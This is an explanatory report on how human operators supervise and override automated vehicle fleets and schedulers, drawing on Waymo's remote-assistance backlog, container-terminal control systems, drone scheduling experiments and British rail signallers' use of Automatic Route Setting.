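Waymo published its explanation a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. These requests rose sharply and created a backlog. Some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

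The account does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but an invented example shows how a queue can grow in such conditions. Suppose a power cut makes each of the 70 vehicles shared by the five operators ask for help after 4 minutes of driving instead of 19. Together, the operators can answer five requests a minute, so each vehicle gets help about once every 14 minutes. It spends 4 of those minutes driving, 9 waiting and 1 receiving help. At any moment, about 45 of the 70 vehicles are waiting.

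If the power cut lasts two hours and the operators' utilisation is 100 per cent during it and 70 per cent for the other 22 hours, their average for the day is only 72.5 per cent. A manager who saw only that figure could not tell that most of the fleet had been stuck.

The calculation that gave a mean wait of 15 seconds assumes that requests are unrelated, but a power cut gives many vehicles the same problem at once. A closed lane at a port would likewise affect every vehicle assigned to work beyond it. The stopped vehicles can then block others, which also send requests.

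Goodall described this weakness the year before the power cut. He cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. The estimate assumes one request per 397 hours of driving and five minutes of help each time. But at an average moment, about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone, nearly eight times the number of operators. If an emergency stopped all of those vehicles, the national workforce could not help them all at once.

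The San Francisco failure led Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, to argue that regulators should require companies to prove they can cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage the roads and the communication network as well as cut the power.

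### What companies have disclosed since

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer questions from individual cars, such as whether a route around an obstacle is acceptable, and the car's software can reject the answer. They don't watch the cars continuously or set a schedule for the fleet. The ratio therefore doesn't show how many vehicles a person could supervise while also checking a scheduler's assignments.

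The staffing figure also does not show how often the cars need help. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each request took one minute and the agents spent 70 per cent of their time handling requests, they could answer 2,940 requests an hour, or one for every eight miles driven. The cars may well need help far less often, but the staffing figure alone cannot rule out a rate that high.

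Seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff assist vehicles, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report criticises differences in "response times", but its figures measure only network delay. Typical one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the longest worst-case figure was half a second. A car that waits a minute for a free operator is delayed 120 times as long as that worst case. The companies' published answers on delay therefore omit the wait for an operator, which mattered most in San Francisco.

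Rudin and colleagues propose that companies record the response time for stopped vehicles. To be useful for planning, that record would need to include the longest waits and the busiest hours as well as the average.

Quick answers can also be wrong. According to the senator's report, a National Transportation Safety Board investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. A company that judged its operators only on speed could clear the queue faster but cause more such errors.

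### Ways to shorten the queue

The most direct remedy is to reduce the number of requests. Waymo's main technical response to the power cut was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the invented example, if the vehicles drove for 9 minutes between requests instead of 4, about 20 would be waiting instead of 45. But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, and Waymo's change removes those checks when conditions are unusual. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet.

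Grouping requests keeps a person involved. If 45 vehicles send requests about the same power cut, one operator could spend five minutes deciding how all of them should treat dark junctions in the area. Answering the requests one by one would take five operators nine minutes. Rudin and colleagues mention a tool that could work this way, an electronic boundary that keeps the whole fleet out of an area. Grouping seems particularly suitable for a scheduler, because correcting one closed lane on its map can resolve many bad assignments together. However, a mistake in the answer affects every vehicle in the group, and the benefit of grouping is inferred from the arithmetic; no experiment has tested it directly.

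Ranking requests changes which ones wait but doesn't reduce the operator's work. Suppose one request needs 5 minutes and two others need 1 minute each. If the operator handles the long one first, the three wait 0, 5 and 6 minutes, an average of 3 minutes 40 seconds. If the long one goes last, the average is 1 minute. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that, in simulations, robots surveying an area covered ground much faster when requests were answered shortest first rather than in order of arrival.

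However, the shortest request is not always the most urgent. The vehicle with the 5-minute problem should go first if it is blocking a fire engine. Rudin and colleagues recommend a triage team to sort incidents by severity, as cybersecurity centres do. In a schedule, urgency also depends on how many later tasks a delay would affect, which may not be obvious from the vehicle's report.

Extra staff help with every kind of request, but a fleet would need a lot of them to handle a surge. Doubling the five operators to ten would cut the average wait in the example from 9 minutes to about 2, and the number of vehicles waiting from 45 to about 20. Keeping the queue short throughout the power cut would take more than 14 operators, and on a normal day 14 would be busy only 25 per cent of the time. It makes more sense to train people from other teams to join when the queue grows. Rudin and colleagues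 describe a pool of floating nurses at the University of California, Los Angeles, as a model, and recommend training for several incidents at once. The floating staff have to arrive quickly, though, and a disaster may also leave the teams that lend them short of people.

All these remedies work better if the machines can wait without causing harm. Driverless-car developers told Rudin and colleagues that their vehicles come to a complete stop before requesting and receiving help. This spares the operator a split-second decision, but it can leave the car in a traffic lane. In many of the incidents examined in *When Stopping Fails* (2026), emergency workers at the scene had to contact remote staff or disable the self-driving system by hand. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation in which San Francisco officials said that police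 officers frequently had to deal with stalled robotaxis.

Rudin and colleagues suggest that a car on a fast road could slow down gradually while it requests advice, then pull over if none arrives. Requesting advice early also shortens the stop. In the example with one operator and 14 vehicles, a vehicle that sends its request two minutes before it reaches an obstacle would wait there an average of 77 seconds for the operator's response, instead of 140. This requires the vehicle to recognise the obstacle two minutes ahead, and some requests will prove unnecessary, as with early forecasts in aviation.

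A vehicle must wait where it is safe and does not delay the others. A port vehicle that stops beside a crane may be in no danger, but if it occupies the only loading position, the crane stops too.

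## How an override is made and what it does to the rest of the schedule

When a port vehicle stops in front of a crane, someone usually has to give instructions to move it, assign its next jobs to other vehicles and keep traffic out of the way before work returns to normal. The scheduler has to plan around each change. Automated container terminals make this harder by dividing the schedule between two systems.

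### Who decides what in an automated terminal

The terminal operating system (TOS) tracks containers and allocates work to people and equipment, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Forms of Container Terminal Process Automation*. The equipment control system (ECS) directs the machines. In *Autonomous Terminal Tractor Port Operations*, an informal set of technical notes, the TOS decides which containers to move, taking into account the ship's loading plan, the yard and the order of work at the cranes, and the ECS then picks a vehicle for each job, balancing the cranes' productivity against congestion.

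Suppose the TOS sends a container from a ship to yard block 7, and the ECS gives the job to vehicle 12. A controller has to use the ECS to change the vehicle and the TOS to change the block. If someone diverts the vehicle to block 8 by hand and nobody corrects the TOS, the yard crane at block 7 waits for a container that never arrives. The override also misplaces the container, so the TOS will later send a crane to the wrong block to fetch it.

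The two systems often come from different companies. TBA Group's *Why port automation fails* (2020) says that most terminals buy equipment and software from several suppliers and have to integrate them almost project by project. Jan Cuppens, an engineering director at the port operator DP World, complained in 2017 that semi-automated quay cranes came with "far too many workarounds".

Some information a controller needs may be in neither system. Container Management reports that the TOS made by Tideworks holds container locations, moves and the yard layout, but not staff rosters or maintenance schedules. In a survey of 121 terminal professionals that Tideworks helped to conduct, 53 per cent reported problems integrating their internal systems and 58 per cent still relied on manual data practices.

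### From alarm to automatic running

Process controllers handle exceptions in an automated terminal. In *Human-Machine Interfaces*, Saanen and Shirzad write that the TOS and ECS support these controllers poorly, and that controllers have to combine information from several systems. Saanen and Shirzad both work for TBA, a terminal software company that Saanen founded. Their criticism is an unusual admission from a supplier, though it also helps make the case for the product they go on to describe. *Human-Machine Interfaces* gives no measurements of how long an exception takes to handle or how often controllers make mistakes in handling one.

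Suppose vehicle 12 stalls in a lane with its container on board. The ECS shows that the vehicle has stopped and perhaps gives a fault code. The TOS shows which container the vehicle is carrying and which ship or truck is involved. A camera shows whether other vehicles can get past, and a technician on the radio estimates how long the repair will take. The controller needs all four pieces of information to decide whether to wait or change the plan.

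TBA Group's *Human Machine Interfaces* proposes a screen, the Action Board, that would shorten this search. A warning icon appears on the picture of the quay crane that has a problem. The controller clicks on the crane, opens the delayed row in its work queue and sees the cause. For a fault in an automated vehicle, a notification also gives the time of the report, an explanation, the consequences and advice, with a button to resolve the problem where possible. The consequences are probably the hardest part to get right, since they depend on which later moves need the stalled vehicle, its container or its lane. The article reports no test of whether controllers solve problems faster with the screen.

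The controller now takes vehicle 12 out of service so that the ECS stops giving it jobs. The controller also closes the lane. *Humanised automation*, an opinion piece by the equipment maker Kalmar, says that terminals keep automated and manually driven machines almost entirely apart, so a technician's van presumably can't enter while automated traffic is still using the lane. The TOS lists the container as a load on vehicle 12 until a machine lifts it off.

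In an invented example, five vehicles serve the crane, each with a round trip of 10 minutes, so one arrives every 2 minutes. The detour around the closed lane adds 2 minutes to each trip.

| Situation | Vehicles | Round trip | Crane moves per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 5 | 10 min | 30 |
| Vehicle 12 out of service, lane closed | 4 | 12 min | 20 |
| Vehicle 12 back, lane still closed | 5 | 12 min | 25 |
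| Vehicle 12 back, lane open | 5 | 10 min | 30 |

A controller could easily leave the terminal in the third situation. Every machine works and no alarm sounds, but the crane loses five moves an hour because someone forgot to reopen the lane. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives a similar example from trucks. Some drivers switch off the automatic brake assistant when cars joining a motorway trigger it unnecessarily, then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a temporary interruption, after which the assistant switches itself back on and signals that it has done so.

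That works for a brake assistant, but a lane closure that expired while a technician was still in the lane could kill someone. At the end of the planned closure, the software should prompt the controller to confirm that the lane is clear, and keep it closed until they do. Before vehicle 12 returns to automatic running, the controller also needs to check that its position and load match the records in both systems.

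A misplaced container needs a different kind of correction because the machines are working properly but the record is wrong. The crane goes to the recorded position and finds the wrong container or an empty space, and sending another crane would not help. Someone has to find the container and correct its location in the TOS, along with the location of any container that was wrongly recorded in its place. Identec Solutions' *Operations reliability and the role of IT at container terminals* claims that controlling the twist-locks, which hold containers in place, makes lost containers "a thing of the past", but Identec is a vendor, and this control would not correct a record that was already wrong.

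### The people who handle exceptions now

Staffing figures give a rough idea of how much work is left for operators. ABB, which supplies crane automation, says remote work on automated stacking cranes has become mostly exception handling, and one operator can supervise about 25 of them. Myszka and Opłocki interviewed an ABB representative in 2025 who said fewer than a handful of people manage all 54 stacking cranes at Maasvlakte 2 in Rotterdam. At Long Beach in California, an operator in an ABB video said operators at three desks were looking after 32 cranes, or about 11 per desk, according to Port Technology's *Watch ABB's Final #RemoteCraneOperators Video*. ABB says quay cranes still usually have one operator each because so many steps need a person.

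All these figures come from ABB or its publicity, and none shows how many exceptions reach an operator in an hour. The job also varies a lot between terminals. Informa Markets' announcement of a trade event describes some remote operators who supervise the automation for a few seconds in each crane cycle and others who complete whole moves themselves.

Independent field studies have mostly looked at the experience of operating cranes remotely. *Enhancing the user experience of the crane operator* (Karvonen, Koskinen and Haggren, 2012) drew on 12 interviews and observations in conventional and remote crane work, and concluded that remote operation added uncertainty to the job. *The Impacts of Different Work Locations and Levels of Automation* (Sitompul, 2022) reports interviews with eight operators in Indonesia who had worked with both manual cranes and semi-automated remote ones. The operators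 described good and bad effects of both the new location and the automation.

More camera views do not necessarily make diagnosis easier. *Human–Machine Interface for Remote Crane Operation* (Sitompul, 2022) reviews a study in which six crane operators preferred two camera views of their choice to four fixed ones on the same 32-inch monitor. The four pictures were too small, and the operators found it easier to concentrate on two. This research is useful for designing control rooms, but it concerns the crane operator's job. A process controller who reassigns vehicles also has to understand the plan, which cameras do not show.

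The 2026 interview with Subbu Bhat of Tideworks, mentioned earlier, suggests that AI still makes few live decisions in terminals. In the company's pilot project in Panama, a learned model estimates when trucks will collect their containers, and a human planner uses the estimate. At terminals on the US West Coast, Tideworks software completes most standard gate transactions without a clerk and passes the exceptions to people. Bhat is a vendor too, but his account is more cautious than a sales pitch.

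Tideworks also plans to let terminals send decisions from their own software back into the TOS. A controller might then find that another program had changed the plan and have to work out which of three systems to correct.

### Rejecting a proposal or forcing an assignment

An override can affect one vehicle or the whole terminal. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes a similar range of control at remote ship centres: strategic control, in which an operator instructs the whole fleet; tactical control, which influences one ship's automation; and direct control of the ship's functions.

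Herrmann's taxonomy ranks interventions by how much planning they require from the person. He uses the word "intervention" only for temporary changes. He calls a permanent change to the software a reconfiguration and puts emergency stops in a separate category. The port examples below are invented.

| Level | What the person does | Example in a port |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the automation or rejects a decision, then lets the system resume | Hold a vehicle until a truck has passed |
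| 2 | Takes detailed control, or changes the decision in one case | Send vehicle 5 instead of vehicle 9 |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, a threshold or a rule | Close a lane for 20 minutes |
| 4 | Makes such a change to see what happens | Try another route for an hour |
| 5 | Makes a change that takes effect later | Keep space free for tonight's ship |
| 6 | Influences several linked processes, allowing for side effects | Move a vehicle between ships and adjust both plans |

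Herrmann derived these levels by analysis and has not tested them. They fit isolated decisions better than schedules, because almost every override in a busy schedule has side effects. For example, sending vehicle 5 instead of vehicle 9 looks like level 2, but both vehicles have later jobs, so a controller who wants to know the result needs the planning that Herrmann reserves for level 6.

The narrowest override is rejecting a proposed plan. The old plan then stays in force, or the scheduler proposes a different one. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes a drone planner that flashes a button and plays a sound when it finds a plan at least 5 per cent better than the current one. Suppose the current plan scores 100 and the operator rejects one that scores 108. If nothing else changes, the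 rejected plan will still score 108 at the next calculation, so a planner that followed only this rule would propose it again.

The software can avoid this by treating the rejection as a temporary constraint. Herrmann's first level includes an end point, such as a deadline or the arrival of new information. Without an end point, the scheduler might keep avoiding a good assignment long after the reason for rejecting it had gone.

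To force an assignment, the supervisor fixes one choice and lets the scheduler plan the rest around it. As in the two-crane example, this can move a delay to a crane that the supervisor isn't watching. When vehicle 12 stalled, the crane it served fell to 20 moves an hour. If the controller sends that crane one of the five vehicles from a neighbouring crane, the first crane rises to 25 moves an hour but the second falls from 30 to 24. The terminal loses one move an hour overall, although the controller's screen shows a gain of five. Moving the vehicle may still be a good decision if the first crane's ship has to leave sooner.

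The scheduler may also undo the change without rejecting it. Suppose it is set to keep three vehicles on the way to each crane, and a controller sends crane A a fourth. At the next calculation, the scheduler finds four vehicles assigned to crane A and gives the next free one to another crane, so crane A soon has three again. To keep four, the controller has to change the target. If people force the same assignment again and again, the rule they are overriding is probably wrong, and Herrmann recommends reconfiguring the system.

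Some schedulers don't accept direct assignments. Operators in the MIT experiment could add a task but could not give it to a particular drone. The drones bid for the task according to how much it would improve their own plans, and the highest bidder got it. The drones could also swap tasks later without waiting for the ground station. One participant complained of having to "trick it into doing things".

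Even a simple instruction to skip a job leaves work for later. ABB's *Next level remote operations* describes software that lets a quay crane operator bypass a cell, one of the vertical slots in a ship's hold, if a container can't be unloaded. If that container sits on top of three others, the crane has to come back for four moves, or 8 minutes of work at 30 moves an hour. The vehicles and yard cranes that were due to handle those containers need other work in the meantime. ABB suggests that a second person, the remote checker, sort out such exceptions while the crane operator continues. A supervisor can also replace only part of a decision, as railway signallers sometimes do, but the rest of the decision may depend on the part that was replaced.

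### Closing an area or adding a constraint

When a controller closes an area, the scheduler reroutes the traffic that would have passed through it, so one instruction changes many assignments. Suppose two lanes each carry 40 vehicles an hour and could carry 60. If a controller closes one for half an hour and total traffic stays the same, the open lane receives 80 vehicles an hour, and 10 are waiting by the time the other reopens. Each lane then receives 40 an hour again, so the queue shrinks by 20 an hour and takes another half-hour to clear. A controller who assessed the closure only while it was in force would miss that second half-hour of delay.

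A controller can also add a constraint, such as a rule that a container must reach the crane by 10:30. The scheduler then looks for the best plan that obeys the rule. Removing options can't improve the best score, so the new plan will score the same or worse by the scheduler's own formula, even if the controller has an excellent reason for the change. If the score drops and the display shows nothing else, the constraint will look like a mistake.

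Constraints that are each reasonable can together leave no workable plan. For example, one controller reserves two vehicles for an urgent ship, another closes a lane, and a third sets a deadline that the remaining vehicles can't meet. The scheduler may then keep the old plan, return no plan or break one of the constraints. Clare and colleagues mention a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network that still recommended plans when none could meet every constraint. The user chose the best one and corrected it by hand. This seems more useful in an emergency than an error message, provided the screen shows which constraint the plan breaks.

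### When the schedule will not settle

After an override, the scheduler may keep rearranging the plan. Operations researchers call a schedule "nervous" when small changes in the inputs cause large or frequent changes to it. Suppose vehicle 3 is 118 seconds from a crane and vehicle 4 is 120 seconds away, so the scheduler sends vehicle 3. A lane closure elsewhere then pushes extra traffic onto vehicle 3's route, and at the next calculation vehicle 4 is slightly closer. The scheduler swaps them, but then the traffic reaches vehicle 4 too. If each swap adds 15 seconds while the vehicles change direction, four swaps made to save a few seconds delay the crane by a minute.

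The 5 per cent threshold in the drone planner prevents some of this, because a slightly better plan does not trigger a prompt. The freeze in an airport's landing order has a similar effect. A scheduler can also include the cost of disruption in its objective function:

score = total driving time + penalty × number of changed assignments

With a penalty of 1 minute per changed assignment, a plan that saves 3 minutes of driving but changes four assignments scores 1 minute worse than the current plan, so the scheduler keeps the current plan. The penalty also applies after an override. If a controller forces one assignment and the best way to adapt the others would save 3 minutes with four changes, the scheduler won't adapt them, and they will still suit the decision the controller replaced. Suspending the penalty for one recalculation after each override could solve this.

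Frequent changes also make it harder for controllers to check the plan. If the plan changes every 30 seconds and a controller needs a minute to check a proposal, the plan will be out of date before they finish. The controller may then lock several assignments by hand just to stop them changing, which leaves the scheduler fewer ways to deal with the next problem.

### Changing what the scheduler aims for

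The overrides described so far change the plan or the options available to the scheduler. A supervisor can also change the weights in the objective function, which alters how the scheduler compares every plan. Clare and colleagues tested this with 30 people, mostly students. Each supervised four simulated vehicles, three in the air and one on the water, in two 20-minute missions. The task was much the same as in Southern's drone simulations, except that in one mission the instructions changed every five minutes.

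The first group of ten operators used a planner with a fixed objective function. The second group could select one of five priorities at a time, such as covering more area, tracking targets or saving fuel, and the third could select any combination. Selected priorities had a weight of 1 and unselected ones had a weight of 0.05, except for destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected.

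These weights make each choice quite drastic. Suppose plan P tracks 80 per cent of the known targets and covers 30 per cent of the area, while plan Q tracks 20 per cent and covers 60 per cent. With both priorities selected, P scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and Q scores 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If the operator selects only area, P scores 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.34 and Q scores 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.61, so the planner switches from P to Q and stops tracking most of the targets. In the real system, selecting area coverage also made the vehicles ignore search tasks that the operator had created, so a broad override could cancel an earlier narrow one.

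The three groups did not differ significantly in how much area they searched, how many targets they found, how well they tracked them or how many hostile ones they destroyed. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

The group that could combine priorities had better situation awareness. They relabelled unknown targets more accurately than the fixed group after receiving new information (p = 0.003). They also answered questions about the mission more accurately, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057). The tests treated the 60 missions as independent, although each person completed two, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values suggest. Clare and colleagues think managing the goals kept people more involved, which fits the earlier explanation of how passive supervisors fall out of the loop.

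The paper reports "fewer interventions" for people who could combine priorities. They changed priorities an average of 12.4 times per mission, compared with 28.3 times, or once every 42 seconds, for people limited to one. The group with the fixed objective could not change priorities, so the result does not show that adjustable weights reduce interventions overall. It suggests that restricting a control makes people use it more often.

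The single-priority control's only advantage was that its users found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the main goal. But three of its ten users destroyed a target when the instructions forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If those three had been distributed at random among the 30 participants, all of them would have been in this group about 3 per cent of the time. Clare and colleagues suspect that the extra interaction increased the risk of error, but could not rule out inexperience or poor training.

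Being able to adjust the weights added no measurable workload. People who could combine priorities rated their performance and confidence highest, but they were no more satisfied with the plans. In an earlier six-person experiment that Clare and colleagues cite, people also preferred more control, but a version with fixed weights produced the best plans as judged by target value and mission time. The participants had also considered other factors, such as risk. Adjustable weights can therefore bring the plan closer to the operator's goals but further from the organisation's.

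The experiment supports letting port controllers combine priorities, but it gives no reason to expect more container moves. It also dates from 2012 and used simulated vehicles, with no cranes depending on their arrival. Changing the weights may also have little effect, as with the emergency priorities in the Schiphol simulations. A preview of the new plan would show the controller whether a change does nothing, helps one ship or rearranges the whole yard.

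### Manual control and stopping everything

When a supervisor switches a machine to manual, the scheduler stops directing it and has to plan around what the supervisor does. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* notes that an operator who takes direct control of a ship needs to coordinate the change with the automation. In a port, the scheduler needs data on at least which machine is under manual control and when it will be available again. Otherwise it may give the machine new jobs or leave a crane waiting for it. Other people also need to know who is in control, so Herrmann recommends that the interface show this before, during and after an intervention.

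Manual control also takes a lot of attention. If one person supervises 25 stacking cranes and takes over one for five minutes, nobody is watching the other 24 unless a colleague steps in. The crane may also be away from its planned position when the person hands it back, so the scheduler should calculate a new plan from its actual position before the crane moves again.

Stopping everything needs the least planning at the moment of the decision, but it puts the schedule out of date. If eight cranes each make 30 moves an hour, a 15-minute stop loses 60 moves. If each crane can make at most 32 moves an hour, catching up takes nearly four hours. Restarting is also difficult because the old plan is based on positions and times that no longer hold, and a new plan that releases every vehicle at once can cause a traffic jam.

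Herrmann points out that people avoid an emergency stop if the restart is slow and costly, and may instead let a doubtful process continue or find an unofficial way around it. A smaller stop is easier to use. HHLA's *Human machine interaction* describes how scanners at the CTA terminal in Hamburg compare the area around a crane with how it should look, and the software stops the crane if it finds an unknown object. A 15-minute stop at one crane loses seven or eight moves instead of 60, and the other cranes can keep working as long as the stopped one isn't blocking their vehicles.

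## Why operators override systems they only partly understand

Operators who stop a crane or hold back a train usually know what they want to achieve. They often know much less about why the scheduler selected a different action, and sometimes they act before it has selected one. Signallers on British railways have long worked this way with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which British Rail introduced in 1989 (Bickell, *Automation in railway control*). Researchers have watched signallers use it at work, interviewed them and tested them in a simulator.

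### How Automatic Route Setting works

A train can proceed only after a signaller or the ARS software has set a route for it, which means moving the points and clearing the signals. ARS matches each approaching train to its planned path in the timetable and sets the route when the train needs it. If late trains compete for a junction, ARS compares their delays and applies weightings that programmers chose for that stretch of line. It repeats the calculation every ten seconds.

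Every route also has to pass through the interlocking, a separate safety system that blocks conflicting routes. A poor decision by ARS therefore normally causes a delay rather than a collision. In interviews for Balfe (2010), *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, signallers who doubted ARS still trusted the interlocking completely.

ARS does not show which route it will set next. A signaller can query it about a particular train, but the answer reflects the latest calculation, and the next calculation may differ. One signaller asked why a freight train was waiting and learned that another train had priority. Thirty seconds later, ARS set the freight train's route anyway.

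On older control panels, a train stopped if the signaller did nothing. With Automatic Route Setting (ARS), the train keeps going unless the signaller steps in, so a signaller who disagrees with the software has to act before it sets the route. In a video from 1999, a signaller who wanted one train to follow another tried to block the route, but ARS had already set it.

### What signallers do while the software runs

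*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes 24 observations of 21 experienced signallers at eight workstations in four control centres. Each observation ran from 4.30 to 6 pm, and the observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |
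| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

A typical signaller spent nine per cent of the 90 minutes, or about eight minutes, intervening. Interventions with the trackerball, the signallers' usual control, took eight seconds on average, so a typical signaller made roughly 60 of them, or one every minute and a half. The most active signaller spent 17 minutes intervening and the least active less than one. Signallers at the same workstation also differed, although they handled almost identical traffic.

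The 9 per cent combines corrections with work that ARS could not do, so many of these interventions were not overrides. For example, ARS cannot send a second train into an occupied platform, so signallers have to set that route themselves. They told Balfe that they also intervened to deal with late trains, put trains in the right order and bring them out of depots. Some said they did not trust ARS to set certain routes.

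The observations are also older than the 2018 paper suggests. They appear in Balfe's 2010 thesis, so they describe ARS as it was then.

### Does understanding lead to fewer overrides?

After the observations, the signallers rated 19 statements about ARS. Balfe and colleagues classed each signaller as a low, medium or high intervener relative to others at the same workstation, then compared the low and high groups. Low interveners agreed more strongly that they trusted ARS and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. High interveners were more likely to call it unpredictable. The groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was.

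The paper concludes that understanding may matter more in real control rooms than reliability or competence, which laboratory studies had found most important. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. After exclusions, 19 people remained, and the main analysis compared eight low interveners with five high ones. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference in perceived competence does not show that competence is unimportant.

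The researchers also compared 19 statements across three behaviours (monitoring, intervening and quiet time), making 57 tests, of which nine were significant at the 5 per cent level. If there were no real differences, about three would be significant by chance. Nine is more than that, but people tend to answer related statements alike, so a few unusual signallers could produce several significant results together. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.05 / 57, or about 0.0009. None of the nine results meets this threshold, as the lowest p-value is about 0.016. The paper reports no correction.

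A single afternoon may also not show how often a signaller usually intervenes. The researchers observed one signaller at the same workstation on two days when trains ran smoothly, and his level of intervention differed greatly between them. Another signaller chose not to use ARS at all. The paper does not list him among the exclusions, so his ordinary route setting presumably counted as intervention.

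Even if the link is real, it could run in either direction. Signallers who understand ARS may see less need to intervene, but those who always set the route first never find out what ARS would have done, and so have fewer chances to understand it. Balfe describes a control centre in Edinburgh where signallers at first preferred to work without ARS. Managers insisted they leave it on, and the signallers gradually became better at using it and came to prefer it. This suggests use can build understanding, although ARS's programming and timetable data also improved over that period. A fairer test would teach a randomly chosen half of the signallers how ARS ranks trains and see whether they then intervened less than the other half.

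The questionnaire also measured only how well signallers thought they understood ARS. Six disagreed that ARS always makes the same decision in the same circumstances, although it follows fixed rules. When two situations look identical to a signaller, the delays the software calculates may still differ by a few seconds, which is enough to change which train goes first.

### Trust that depends on the situation

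Operators override good decisions when they trust a system too little and miss bad ones when they trust it too much, so their trust needs to match the system's reliability. In laboratory studies that Balfe and colleagues review, people tended to use automation only as far as they trusted it, and their confidence in their own ability also affected how much they used it.

The signallers rated ARS very differently in normal and disrupted running, so a single trust score can mislead. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 4.57 to the statement that ARS performs well in normal running and 1.67 to the same statement about disrupted running. Their average for "I trust ARS" was 2.90, which a manager who saw only that figure could misread as a lukewarm view of ARS in all conditions.

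These ratings still do not show that their trust was well calibrated, because the study did not measure how often ARS made good decisions. A signaller who expects ARS to handle 80 per cent of conflicts between late trains well has calibrated trust if that figure is correct, but too little trust if the true figure is 95 per cent.

One signaller trusted ARS when it answered a query by reporting that it was holding a train for a certain time, but not when it reported that another train had priority. This makes sense if the holding time is fixed, because ARS recalculates priorities every ten seconds.

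### Working around an unpredictable system

Balfe interviewed eight working signallers and two experts who had managed control centres with ARS. She also analysed eight videos of signallers that other researchers had recorded in 1999. Most interviewees liked ARS, with reservations. They knew that it followed the timetable, but few could explain in detail how it chose between conflicting trains. One said it still surprised him after 17 years. They had received no standard training on it and had learned mostly from experience and colleagues.

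The only interviewee who supported ARS without reservation used a simpler version, which he found predictable. It followed the timetable and did not try to resolve conflicts, because there had been no money to program it for the junctions. This is only one interview, but it suggests that a less capable scheduler can sometimes be easier to supervise.

Even this version once sent a train in a direction he didn't expect. He thought it was a mistake until he checked the timetable and found that the train's planned route had changed. If he had overridden ARS immediately, he would have sent the train the wrong way.

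Signallers could control ARS by turning it off for part of the area, taking a single train out of it or setting a route before it did. Their favourite method was to use a reminder, a marker on the screen that stops both signallers and ARS from setting a particular route. For instance, to hold back an outgoing train until another had arrived, a signaller could put a reminder on the outgoing train's signal and remove it later.

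This method works even when the signaller cannot predict ARS, because they only need to know which train should go first. Suppose ARS chooses the right order at a junction nine times out of ten, and a wrong order causes 5 minutes of delay. A signaller who always knows the right order and always steps in saves half a minute of delay per conflict on average, for perhaps eight seconds of work. But if the signaller is also wrong one time in ten, the interventions save nothing on average.

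Using reminders to hold back trains also creates a safety risk. Reminders are meant to protect places such as a section of track where people are working. Balfe warns that signallers who regularly remove them to let trains through could remove one that is protecting a worker. She suggests giving signallers a separate tool for holding back trains, with a different name and appearance.

### Overriding a system that helps

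A system can be useful even if operators override it often. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson had six experienced signallers from London test three levels of automation in a simulator. At the lowest level, the signallers set every route by hand. At the middle level, they could set "auto-routes", which sent every train along a chosen path until the signaller cancelled it. At the highest level, ARS set the routes.

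Each signaller worked for 30 minutes at each level, in varying order. Halfway through, the researchers closed a station platform. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored the train service against the timetable.

| Measure | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Workload before the closure | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
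| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

With ARS, workload was lowest, and performance was highest and varied least between signallers. However, performance was not significantly better with ARS than with auto-routes, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes.

The platform closure increased workload most with ARS, by almost two points compared with a little over one at the other levels of automation. The signallers suddenly had to work out routes around the platform and stop ARS from setting unsuitable ones. With ARS, they spent nearly five times as long placing reminders as with auto-routes. They had to protect the closed platform at every level, so the researchers attribute the extra reminders to controlling ARS.

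The performance scores therefore describe the signallers and the software working together. They don't show what ARS would have achieved alone or whether each reminder helped. The researchers also could not separate performance before the closure from performance after it, so the small study does not establish whether ARS helped as much during the disruption as before it.

### The Witham level crossing

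Changing how a system works can also affect people the operator cannot see. On 24 January 2013, a train travelling at almost 100 mph killed a cyclist at Motts Lane, a level crossing near Witham station in Essex. The crossing's warning lights were red. In *Fatal accident at Motts Lane level crossing, Witham, Essex* (2014), the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found that these lights often stayed red for much longer than the design intended, partly because of how signallers in London were using the system.

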